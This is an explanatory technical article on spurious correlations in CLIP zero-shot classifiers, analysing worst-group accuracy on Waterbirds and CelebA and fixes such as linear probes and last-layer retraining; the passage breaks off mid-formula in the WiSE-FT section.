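# Fixing spurious correlations in CLIP zero-shot classifiers: methods, evidence and links to social-bias debiasing

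## CLIP zero-shot classifiers, groups and worst-group accuracy

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training places the vector, or embedding, of a picture close to the embedding of a caption that fits it. CLIP can therefore classify images without any labelled examples. A user writes one sentence per class, and the classifier gives each picture the class whose sentence has the nearest embedding. Such zero-shot classifiers do well on many standard datasets but can fail badly on particular kinds of picture, such as a waterbird in front of a forest. Researchers have since proposed various fixes.

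### From captions to a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Each training batch contains $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, so there are $N^2$ ways to match an image with a text, and only $N$ of these are real pairs. The image and text encoders are trained together to raise the cosine similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lower it for the other $N^2 - N$. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length one, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

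Write $u_i$ for the scaled embedding of picture $i$ and $t_i$ for that of its caption. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i \cdot t_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot t_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for picture $i$ out of all captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, which keeps $\tau$ from falling below 0.01.

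This loss does not separate an object from its surroundings. If captions that mention gulls mostly accompany pictures of the sea, the encoders can lower the loss by using the sea to match pictures with captions.

Classification reuses the same machinery. For each class $c$ the user writes a prompt, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns it into a vector $w_c$ of length one. For a picture with embedding $u$, the probability of class $c$ is

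$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{e^{u \cdot w_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u \cdot w_k/\tau}}.$$

This last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The whole procedure has the form of a linear classifier without a bias term. Unusually, the text encoder produces the weights from the class names, and no one fits them to examples. The wording of the prompts therefore affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of object photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by using the default sentence instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

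A small example with invented numbers shows how little it takes to change an answer. Suppose a picture of a gull over the sea has cosine similarity 0.27 with "a photo of a waterbird" and 0.25 with "a photo of a landbird". At $\tau = 0.01$ the scores are 27 and 25, and the softmax gives waterbird a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88. Now put the same gull in front of a forest, and let the similarities move to 0.25 and 0.26. The scores become 25 and 26, the probability of waterbird drops to about 0.27, and the classifier answers "landbird". A shift of two hundredths in one cosine and one hundredth in the other was enough. (The temperature affects only how confident the answer looks. The class with the larger cosine wins at any temperature.)

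With two classes, the decision depends only on the sign of $u \cdot (w_{\text{water}} - w_{\text{land}})$. If the difference between the class vectors has a component along the direction that encodes a water background, the background affects the score. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, measured this in the text embeddings. The landbird vector had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a prompt describing a land background and 0.66 with one describing water, while the waterbird vector had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. They take this as a sign that the classifier uses the background. The evidence is indirect because it compares text embeddings only with each other, and a bias in them harms accuracy only if the image embeddings vary along the same direction.

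### Groups and the worst-group error

Water behind a bird is a spurious attribute: a feature that goes along with the class in some body of data but does not define it. The standard way of measuring the harm comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who were studying ordinary trained networks before CLIP existed. They divide the data into groups, one for each combination of a class and a value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example, the worst-group error of a classifier $f$ is

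$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the error rate in the group where the classifier does worst. Worst-group accuracy is one minus that rate.

The maximum of the four group errors bounds the classifier's expected error even when the groups' proportions $q_1, \dots, q_4$ are unknown. The expected error is the average of the group errors with weights $q_g$, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. A worst-group accuracy of 80% therefore guarantees an expected accuracy of at least 80% for any mixture of the groups. The guarantee does not cover a background that no group contains, or a second shortcut that varies within the groups.

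Sagawa and colleagues also proposed a training method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss over the training set. It requires a group label for every training example. With standard settings, Group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy on a bird benchmark from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on a face benchmark it stayed at 41.1%. The benefit was limited because a large network can fit its training set perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves little for Group DRO to reduce. The method worked well on both benchmarks once Sagawa and colleagues prevented this perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large weights (84.6% on birds, 86.7% on faces) or by stopping training early (86.0% and 88.3%).

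Papers on CLIP mostly adopted the measure, worst-group accuracy, rather than the training method. They usually also report the gap, which is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. The gap can mislead on its own, because a classifier that guesses at random between two classes scores 50% in every group and so has a gap of zero. A classifier that scores well below 50% in some group is doing worse than chance, which means it is being steered towards the wrong answer there.

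### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built the bird benchmark, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which includes an outline of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. They used the species labels in the bird dataset to define two classes. Waterbirds are seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other species are landbirds. Water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, about 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

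CelebA contains about 200,000 real photographs of celebrities, each with a list of attribute labels. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is sex, which the dataset records as male or female. More than 94% of the blond people in the training set are women (*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 2025). The table gives the group sizes for both datasets, taken from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

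| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
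| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the Waterbirds training set, each background predicts a class. Landbirds appear in 98% of the pictures with a land background, and waterbirds in 85% of those with a water background. In the CelebA training set, only one value of the attribute, male, strongly predicts the class. About 98% of the men are not blond, but 76% of the women are not blond either. A network that learns the CelebA shortcut will therefore mostly fail on one group, blond men.

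The even split of the Waterbirds test set creates a problem for the average. Take a classifier that gets 95% right when bird and background match and 50% right when they do not. Half of the test pictures are mismatched, so its plain average is 72.5%. On data with the proportions of the training set, where only 240 of 4,795 pictures are mismatched, it would score far higher. For this reason Sagawa and colleagues report an adjusted average accuracy,

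$$\text{Acc}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $n$ the size of the training set. For the classifier just described this comes to 92.7%. The two averages differ by 20 points, and so do the gaps computed from them, though the classifier is the same and its worst-group accuracy is 50% either way.

Differences of this size appear in published results. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Waterbirds, *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) reports an average accuracy of 92.2%, while Chuang and colleagues report 77.3%, although their worst-group figures are only three points apart. Computing the average differently would produce this pattern. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is therefore comparable across papers only if they compute the average the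 same way. This matters much less on CelebA, because the test set has roughly the same group proportions as the training set.

A different weakness of CelebA is that its smallest test group, blond men, has only 180 pictures, so each picture accounts for more than half a percentage point of the group's accuracy. If a classifier gets 80% of them right, the standard error from sampling alone is about 3 points, so a two-point lead for one method over another may be due to chance. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set have 642 pictures each, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points at the same accuracy.

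### A test built for trained models

Training on Waterbirds or CelebA can teach a network to rely on spurious correlations. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so a network that relies on the background and misclassifies all of them loses only about one percentage point of average training accuracy. At test time, this reliance lowers accuracy on the groups where the correlation fails. Sagawa and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

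Researchers still use both datasets in this way. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) adds synthetic images of rare kinds of example and reaches worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses the same Waterbirds split and four training groups.

A zero-shot CLIP classifier has no such training phase. Its encoders may have been trained on some of the original photographs from the web, but its class weights were not fitted to the 4,795 composites or their labels. The rarity of waterbirds on land in that set therefore cannot explain why CLIP misclassifies them. Zero-shot evaluation uses the training counts only to weight the adjusted average. Zhang and Ré treat it as an open question whether CLIP would fail in the same way as trained networks, and set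 out to measure it.

If CLIP fails on a group, there must be another cause. Web captions may associate the class name with the background. The prompt may describe the class poorly, since most people don't caption a picture of a puffin "waterbird", and "not blond" covers everything from black hair to grey. The pasted pictures may be unlike the images the encoder was trained on, or the birds in one group may be harder to recognise. Any of these could cause low worst-group accuracy, but only the first is strictly a spurious correlation.

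There is evidence that CLIP does differ from networks trained on these benchmarks. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's accuracy did not drop for blond men, the group on which networks trained on CelebA do badly, so they left CelebA out of their experiments. They did find large differences between groups on Waterbirds. A benchmark can therefore contain a strong correlation that CLIP never learned, and a method tested on it may have little to fix. However, a new layer trained on top of CLIP's embeddings with the Waterbirds or CelebA training set learns from the skewed groups, so it is open to the same problem as a network trained on those images.

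The first question about any proposed fix is therefore whether it raises worst-group accuracy, by how much, and whether it does so because the classifier has stopped relying on the spurious attribute. The second is whether fixes designed around backgrounds also reduce social bias, and whether fixes designed around social bias also raise worst-group accuracy. This second question arises because CelebA's spurious attribute is sex, so a gain for blond men looks like a gain in fairness. Research on social bias uses other measures, such as MaxSkew, which measures how over-represented one demographic group is among the top search results, and the equal opportunity difference, which compares true-positive rates between two groups of people. A model could recognise blond hair equally well in men and women and still return mostly men for "a photo of a smart person". Chuang and colleagues tested one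 method on both worst-group accuracy and MaxSkew.

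## Group-by-group measurements of unmodified CLIP

In 2022 Zhang and Ré tested eleven pretrained models on nine benchmarks without first training them on the benchmark data. Seven were CLIP models, two were CLOOB models, a variant of CLIP, and two were text-only language models. The largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 80.7 percentage points. The table gives their results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the seven image benchmarks.

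| Benchmark | What separates groups within a class | Worst group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 36.6% | 92.2% | 55.6 |
| CelebA | Sex | 74.0% | 81.9% | 7.9 |
| Living-17 | Subclass | 6.0% | 86.7% | 80.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | Subclass | 6.0% | 72.3% | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | Source dataset | 31.4% | 69.8% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Source dataset | 39.1% | 69.9% | 30.8 |
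| FMoW (satellite images) | Continent | 10.5% | 13.2% | 2.7 |

Zhang and Ré's introduction attributes the 80.7-point gap to CelebA, but their results tables place it on Living-17, a set of animal photographs from ImageNet. The groups there are kinds of animal within a broad class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". A low score on one of them means that the class name fits that animal badly, and no background or other spurious attribute need be involved. Only Waterbirds and CelebA in this table test a spurious attribute, and their gaps are 55.6 and 7.9 points. (FMoW has the smallest gap of all because the classifier fails on every continent.)

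Larger encoders did not do better on Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré also tested vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into square patches. Worst-group accuracy was 47.0% for ViT-B/32, 34.0% for ViT-B/16 and 25.7% for ViT-L/14, where B and L stand for base and large and the number is the patch width in pixels. These figures are for the original generation of CLIP models, and they don't show which group had the lowest accuracy.

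### Background and bird type in the four Waterbirds groups

Yang and colleagues published the accuracy of two CLIP models on each of the four groups. The models are a ResNet-50 and a ViT-L/14 that takes pictures 336 pixels wide. The table adds the share of pictures in each group that the classifier labels "waterbird", which equals the accuracy for waterbirds and 100% minus the accuracy for landbirds.

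| Group | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 answers "waterbird" | ViT-L/14 accuracy | ViT-L/14 answers "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 93.44% | 6.56% | 99.29% | 0.71% |
| Landbird on water | 44.92% | 55.08% | 90.20% | 9.80% |
| Waterbird on land | 59.03% | 59.03% | 33.96% | 33.96% |
| Waterbird on water | 91.59% | 91.59% | 55.61% | 55.61% |

With the ResNet, the share of "waterbird" answers is 48.5 points higher on water than on land for landbirds and 32.6 points higher for waterbirds, an average of 40.5. The share is 52.5 points higher for waterbirds than for landbirds on land and 36.5 points higher on water, an average of 44.5. The ResNet therefore relies on the background about as much as on the bird. When the two conflict, their effects nearly cancel out, so the ResNet can hardly tell landbirds on water from waterbirds on land. It answers "waterbird" for 55% of the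 first group and 59% of the second.

For the ViT, by contrast, the background effect averages 15 points and the bird effect 40. But the ViT seldom predicts "waterbird", and it misclassifies 44% of waterbirds on water. The background can't explain those errors, because it favours the correct label. The errors in the ViT's worst group, waterbirds on land, therefore come from a general bias against the "waterbird" label as well as from the land background.

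Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, trained their own version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder and tested it on the same birds. It classified 80.2% of waterbirds correctly on water and 48.1% on land, and 71.7% of landbirds correctly on land and 38.8% on water. Accuracy for both classes was 32 to 33 points lower on the wrong background, which resembles Yang and colleagues' ResNet more than their ViT. The contrast between those two models is therefore not simply one between ResNets and transformers. The comparison is approximate because this task had three possible answers instead of two.

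Ranasinghe and colleagues then changed how the encoder combines information from different parts of the image, and started training from different weights. The losses shrank to 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds. A model can evidently learn from image-caption pairs without depending this much on backgrounds.

Some errors may also arise because CLIP's training data contained few similar pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compared Waterbirds pictures with LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. CLIP was more accurate on pictures that closely resembled images in that collection. This correlation is compatible with a background shortcut, since photographs of gulls in forests are rare on the web.

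### What a different decision threshold could repair

The classifier answers "waterbird" when the score $u \cdot (w_{\text{water}} - w_{\text{land}})$ is above zero, but zero isn't necessarily a good threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more "waterbird" answers in all four groups, which raises accuracy on both waterbird groups and lowers it on both landbird groups. Raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores, so the background still affects them as much as before.

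In Yang and colleagues' figures, the ResNet's worst group is landbirds on water. Raising the threshold helps this group but can only lower accuracy on waterbirds on land, which starts at 59.03%, so no threshold can bring the ResNet's worst-group accuracy above 59.03%. The ViT needs a lower threshold, and accuracy on landbirds on water, which starts at 90.20%, limits the gain.

A rough estimate of the best achievable result needs an assumption about the scores. Suppose that they follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread everywhere. If $r_g$ is the share of "waterbird" answers in group $g$, then $z_g = \Phi^{-1}(r_g)$ is the distance of the group's mean score from the threshold, in standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best threshold makes accuracy equal on the two mismatched groups, at

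$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{waterbird on land}} - z_{\text{landbird on water}}}{2}\right).$$

For the ResNet, the two distances are 0.23 and 0.13, and the formula gives 52%. For the ViT, the distances are −0.41 and −1.29, and the formula gives 67%. A better threshold would therefore improve the ResNet by about 7 points and the ViT by about 33.

Under the same assumption, the ViT's accuracy would rise from 56% to 84% for waterbirds on water and fall from 99% to 95% for landbirds on land. The background effect, averaged over both kinds of bird, would grow from 15 points to about 22, because more pictures would lie close to the threshold. Worst-group accuracy can thus almost double without the classifier relying any less on the background. A method that raises ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 34% to 65% may only have shifted the threshold, but one that raises the ResNet's to 75% must have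 changed how the scores rank the pictures.

### Why the reported averages differ

The four accuracies also help explain the conflicting averages for ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues evidently used the standard test set, because each of their eight accuracies matches a whole number of correctly classified pictures out of the total in one of that set's groups. For example, 1,013 of 2,255 is 44.92%, and 379 of 642 is 59.03%.

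With training weights the ResNet's average is

$$\frac{3498(93.44) + 184(44.92) + 56(59.03) + 1057(91.59)}{4795} = 90.8\%,$$

which is the figure that Yang and colleagues report. With test weights it is

$$\frac{2255(93.44 + 44.92) + 642(59.03 + 91.59)}{5794} = 70.5\%.$$

The choice of weights changes the result by 20 points. For the ViT, the two results are much closer, at 88.5% and 83.7%, because it classifies landbirds on water accurately and this group makes up 39% of the test set.

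Zhang and Ré almost certainly used training weights to calculate their 92.2% average. If it were a plain test average, a worst group at 36.6% would require the other three groups to average at least 99%. Chuang and colleagues report 77.3% with a worst group at 39.6%. The weights alone cannot explain that result, so the classifiers gave different answers to the same pictures. If 77.3% is a plain test average, the worst group must consist of waterbirds, unlike in Yang and colleagues' ResNet results, because a worst group of landbirds on water would limit the average to 76.5% even with every other picture classified correctly. If Chuang and colleagues used training weights, accuracy on pictures with matching backgrounds could be at most about 79%, against 93% in Yang and colleagues' results.

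### Prompt wording and the ViT-L/14 baselines

ViT-L/14 shows a similar disagreement in worst-group accuracy itself. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré report 25.7% and Chuang and colleagues report 45.3%. Both papers list the template "This is a picture of a [class_name].", although Zhang and Ré tried several templates and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The same encoder with the same prompts and test images should give the same predictions, so the stated wording doesn't explain the 19.6-point difference.

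Something unstated must differ, perhaps the prompts actually used, the image preparation or the model version. There is a similar discrepancy within Zhang and Ré's paper, where the main tables give unmodified ResNet-50 a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% on Waterbirds and an appendix table gives 49.8%.

Most later papers report figures between these two. *PRISM* (2025) reports 36.4% for ViT-L/14, and *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports 35.67% for a CLIP ViT. The 35.67% matches 229 of the 642 pictures in a waterbird group but no whole number of the 2,255 in a landbird group, so the worst group is waterbirds, as it is for Yang and colleagues' ViT.

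Prompt wording can still affect worst-group accuracy a great deal. *Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration for Mitigating Multimodal Bias* (2025) tested ViT-L/14 and reported 33.3% with a randomly chosen prompt, 39.6% with an average over several prompts, and 47.8% with its own method of selecting prompts.

| Source | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 25.7% | 87.3% |
| Chuang and colleagues | 45.3% | 84.4% |
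| Yang and colleagues (336-pixel version) | 34.0% | 88.5% |
| *PRISM* | 36.4% | 89.3% |
| *Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration*, two simple prompt options | 33.3% and 39.6% | 93.2% and 92.1% |

These figures seem to move easily because a modest shift in the scores changes them a lot. Under the bell-curve assumption used in the threshold calculation, a shift of about half a standard deviation moves the figure for waterbirds on land from 25.7% to 45.3%. A new prompt changes the class vectors and can easily cause a shift of that size. A ten-point improvement over another paper's baseline is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the paper proposing the method reruns the baseline with its own prompts and images.

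The 2025 baselines in the table still use the original CLIP encoders. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that its method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 32.3 points across four encoders, from ViT-B/32 to the much larger ViT-H/14. The unmodified encoders therefore averaged at most 67.7% on the worst group. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared correction methods on SigLIP 2, a newer family of encoders from Google, using photographs of vehicles, and its results were consistent with those on CLIP. Neither set of results breaks accuracy down by group as Yang and colleagues did, so it is unclear whether newer encoders fail more like the ResNet or the ViT.

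### The dispute over blond men in CelebA

Yang and colleagues found that CLIP does no worse on blond men but gave no figures, and other studies report gaps on CelebA. *SegDebias* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that CLIP often predicts hair colour from gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, and that this causes differences between blond women and blond men.

Neither Zhang and Ré nor Chuang and colleagues say which group had the lowest accuracy, but their percentages can help identify it. The test set has 180 blond men, so accuracy on that group can only take values 0.56 percentage points apart. The table compares each reported worst-group accuracy with the nearest values possible for 180 pictures.

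| Source | Encoder | Worst group | Average | Gap | Nearest values for 180 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 81.9% | 7.9 | 73.9%, 74.4% |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 71.9% | 9.8 | 61.7%, 62.2% |
| Chuang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 82.3% | 6.4 | 75.6%, 76.1% |
| Chuang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 87.6% | 14.9 | 72.8% |

If the studies used the standard test set, blond men cannot be the worst group in three of the four cases. They may be the worst group in the fourth, where the figure matches 131 correct answers out of 180, but this is weak evidence because about one in six percentages would match a whole number out of 180 by chance. *PRISM* also lists 72.8% and 87.6% for ViT-L/14, but these numbers may be copied from Chuang and colleagues, so they do not count as a second measurement.

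The reported results mostly don't contradict each other, because they concern different groups. Yang and colleagues made a claim about blond men, while at least three of the reported gaps come from some other group. Blond men also account for very few of CLIP's errors on this dataset. An average accuracy of 81.9% means roughly 3,600 errors on 19,962 test pictures, and at most 180 of those can involve blond men.

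CLIP may still use sex as a cue when it classifies hair colour. If it used a woman's face as a sign of blond hair, it would miss some blond men, but it would also label some dark-haired women blond. Non-blond women could then be the worst group, and the published averages neither confirm nor rule this out. The text embeddings do associate blond hair more with women and dark hair more with men. Chuang and colleagues found that the vector for blond hair had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with prompts describing women and 0.77 with prompts describing men, while the vector for dark hair had similarities of 0.78 and 0.83.

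The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. ViT-L/14 had gaps of 6.5 and 2.4 points on CelebA with the two simple prompt options in *Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration*. To settle whether the shortcut exists, a study would have to report how often CLIP predicts "blond" in each of the four groups. Readers can work out the equivalent rates for waterbirds from Yang and colleagues' table. If CLIP predicted "blond" more often for women than for men with the same hair colour, that would point to the shortcut, regardless of which group had the lowest accuracy.

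## Experiments that retrain a linear layer on frozen embeddings

A linear probe keeps CLIP's image encoder unchanged but learns the class vectors from labelled images, by minimising the average loss over a training set, instead of taking them from the text encoder. When Zhang and Ré trained a probe on ResNet-50 embeddings of CelebA, average accuracy rose from 81.9% for zero-shot CLIP to 94.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% to 11.9%.

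The probe's worst group must be blond men. Its average error is 5.3%, so a group with 88.1% error can make up at most 6% of the pictures. Blond men make up about 1%, and the next smallest group, blond women, makes up more than 12%. The zero-shot classifier had a different worst group, so it recognised at least 74% of blond men before training on CelebA.

### Why a probe sacrifices rare groups

On the training data, the spurious attribute is useful information. Let $e$ be the evidence about the bird itself, $a$ the background, and $n_{y,a}$ the number of training pictures with class $y$ and background $a$. If the evidence about the bird doesn't depend on the background within each class, then

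$$\log\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid e,a)}{P(\text{landbird}\mid e,a)} = \log\frac{p(e\mid \text{waterbird})}{p(e\mid \text{landbird})} + \log\frac{n_{\text{waterbird},a}}{n_{\text{landbird},a}}.$$

The last term depends only on the group counts. On land there are 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds, so the background alone puts the odds at 62 to 1 against a waterbird. On water the odds are nearly 6 to 1 in favour. For a man in CelebA, they are 48 to 1 against blond hair. A probe that minimises average loss learns to use these odds, and it predicts the less likely class only when the other evidence in the image is strong enough to outweigh them.

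Clearer evidence about the bird should therefore protect the rare groups, which may explain why the encoders differ on Waterbirds. The probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9% with ResNet-50 but raised it from 25.7% to 65.9% with ViT-L/14. A better threshold alone might achieve a similar 67% with ViT-L/14, according to the earlier bell-curve estimate, but its average accuracy would be only about 91%. The probe's average was 97.6%, so it must also have ranked the pictures better.

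Among the CLIP encoders here, only ResNet-50 has lower accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with a linear probe than zero-shot. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports probe accuracies on this group of 62.9% for ResNet-101, 56.8% for ViT-B/32 and 66.5% for ViT-B/16, all higher than zero-shot. On Living-17, where the training groups are nearly equal in size, the probe improved even ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy, from 6.0% to 53.3%.

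### Deep feature reweighting

If every group has the same number of training pictures, the last term in the formula is zero and the background no longer predicts the class. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) applies this idea to the last layer of a trained network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training already produces good features for the intended class but the last layer gives the spurious features too much weight.

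A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test images and 93.7% when the same birds were shown against plain grey. For another network, trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94.0%. Both networks had evidently learned to tell the birds apart.

DFR then works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the full training set in the ordinary way.
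2. Take held-out pictures with known groups, keep all of the smallest group, and draw equally many from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set yields 133 per group, or 532 pictures, and CelebA yields 182 per group, or 728.
3. Compute the embeddings that enter the last layer, and rescale each coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one.
4. Discard the last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues chose its strength with half of the validation data and then refitted on all of it.
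5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Refitting one layer on the small balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. Group DRO, which used a fully labelled training set, scored 91.4% and 88.9%. The balanced set was too small to train a whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all layers on it from scratch, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%.

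Most of these results come from networks that, unlike CLIP's frozen encoder, were trained on the benchmark itself. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer of a network trained only on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. The gap may exist because ImageNet has many bird classes but none for hair colour.

Later work supports the group-count explanation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set. Refitting the last layer brought significant gains over ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Their measurements did not support their initial suspicion that the benefit came from how features cluster during training. They used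 ImageNet and text networks rather than CLIP, but the group-count argument doesn't depend on the encoder.

Training on balanced groups does not guarantee that a classifier ignores the spurious attribute. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

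### CLIP comparisons that infer the groups

Zhang and Ré included DFR in their comparisons but assumed that the training data had no group labels. Instead, they grouped pictures by whether the zero-shot classifier had classified them correctly. They then balanced the groups by either discarding pictures from the larger ones (subsampling) or repeating pictures from the smaller ones (upsampling).

Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The row with true groups comes from *Project-Probe-Aggregate* and the others from Zhang and Ré.

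| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| DFR, inferred groups, subsampled | 63.9 / 91.8 | 76.9 / 92.5 | 51.9 / 95.7 | 76.3 / 92.1 |
| DFR, inferred groups, upsampled | 51.3 / 92.4 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 |
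| DFR, true groups | 73.2 / 83.8 | 80.0 / 92.8 | 89.7 / 97.8 | 85.6 / 90.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 49.8 / 91.0 | 85.6 / 88.6 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 80.0 / 87.4 |

The rows with inferred groups do not test the original method, because the zero-shot classifier's mistakes do not identify the rare groups well. When *Project-Probe-Aggregate* checked this on the Waterbirds training set with ResNet-50, the mistakes included 46.4% of the worst group, and only 15.6% of the pictures flagged as minority examples belonged to that group. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, using the true groups gave 89.7%, at least 23 points more than using inferred ones.

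The match is even worse on CelebA. The zero-shot ResNet has a worst-group accuracy of 74.0%, so it misclassifies at most 26% of any group. Blond people make up about 15% of the data, so they account for at most 4 of the 18 percentage points of average error. At least three quarters of the mistakes are therefore on non-blond people whom the classifier labels blond, and very few are on blond men.

Yet upsampling reached 89.6% on CelebA. Balancing the classes may account for part of this. Giving blond and non-blond pictures equal total weight reduces the weighted ratio of non-blond to blond men from 48:1 to about 8:1, even if no one identifies the blond men.

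Resampling and tuning choices also affect these results. With ResNet-50, subsampling scores 12.6 points higher than upsampling on Waterbirds but 12.7 points lower on CelebA. Using the true group labels gives 80.0% on CelebA, compared with 89.6% from upsampling inferred groups, even though the true labels are more accurate. A low DFR score in a CLIP comparison is therefore weak evidence against group-balanced refitting.

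### Mixing the probe with the zero-shot classifier

WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning, combines the trained probe with the original classifier. For two classes, let $v_{\text{zs}}$ and $v_{\text{probe}}$ be the differences between the class vectors in each classifier. The mixed score is

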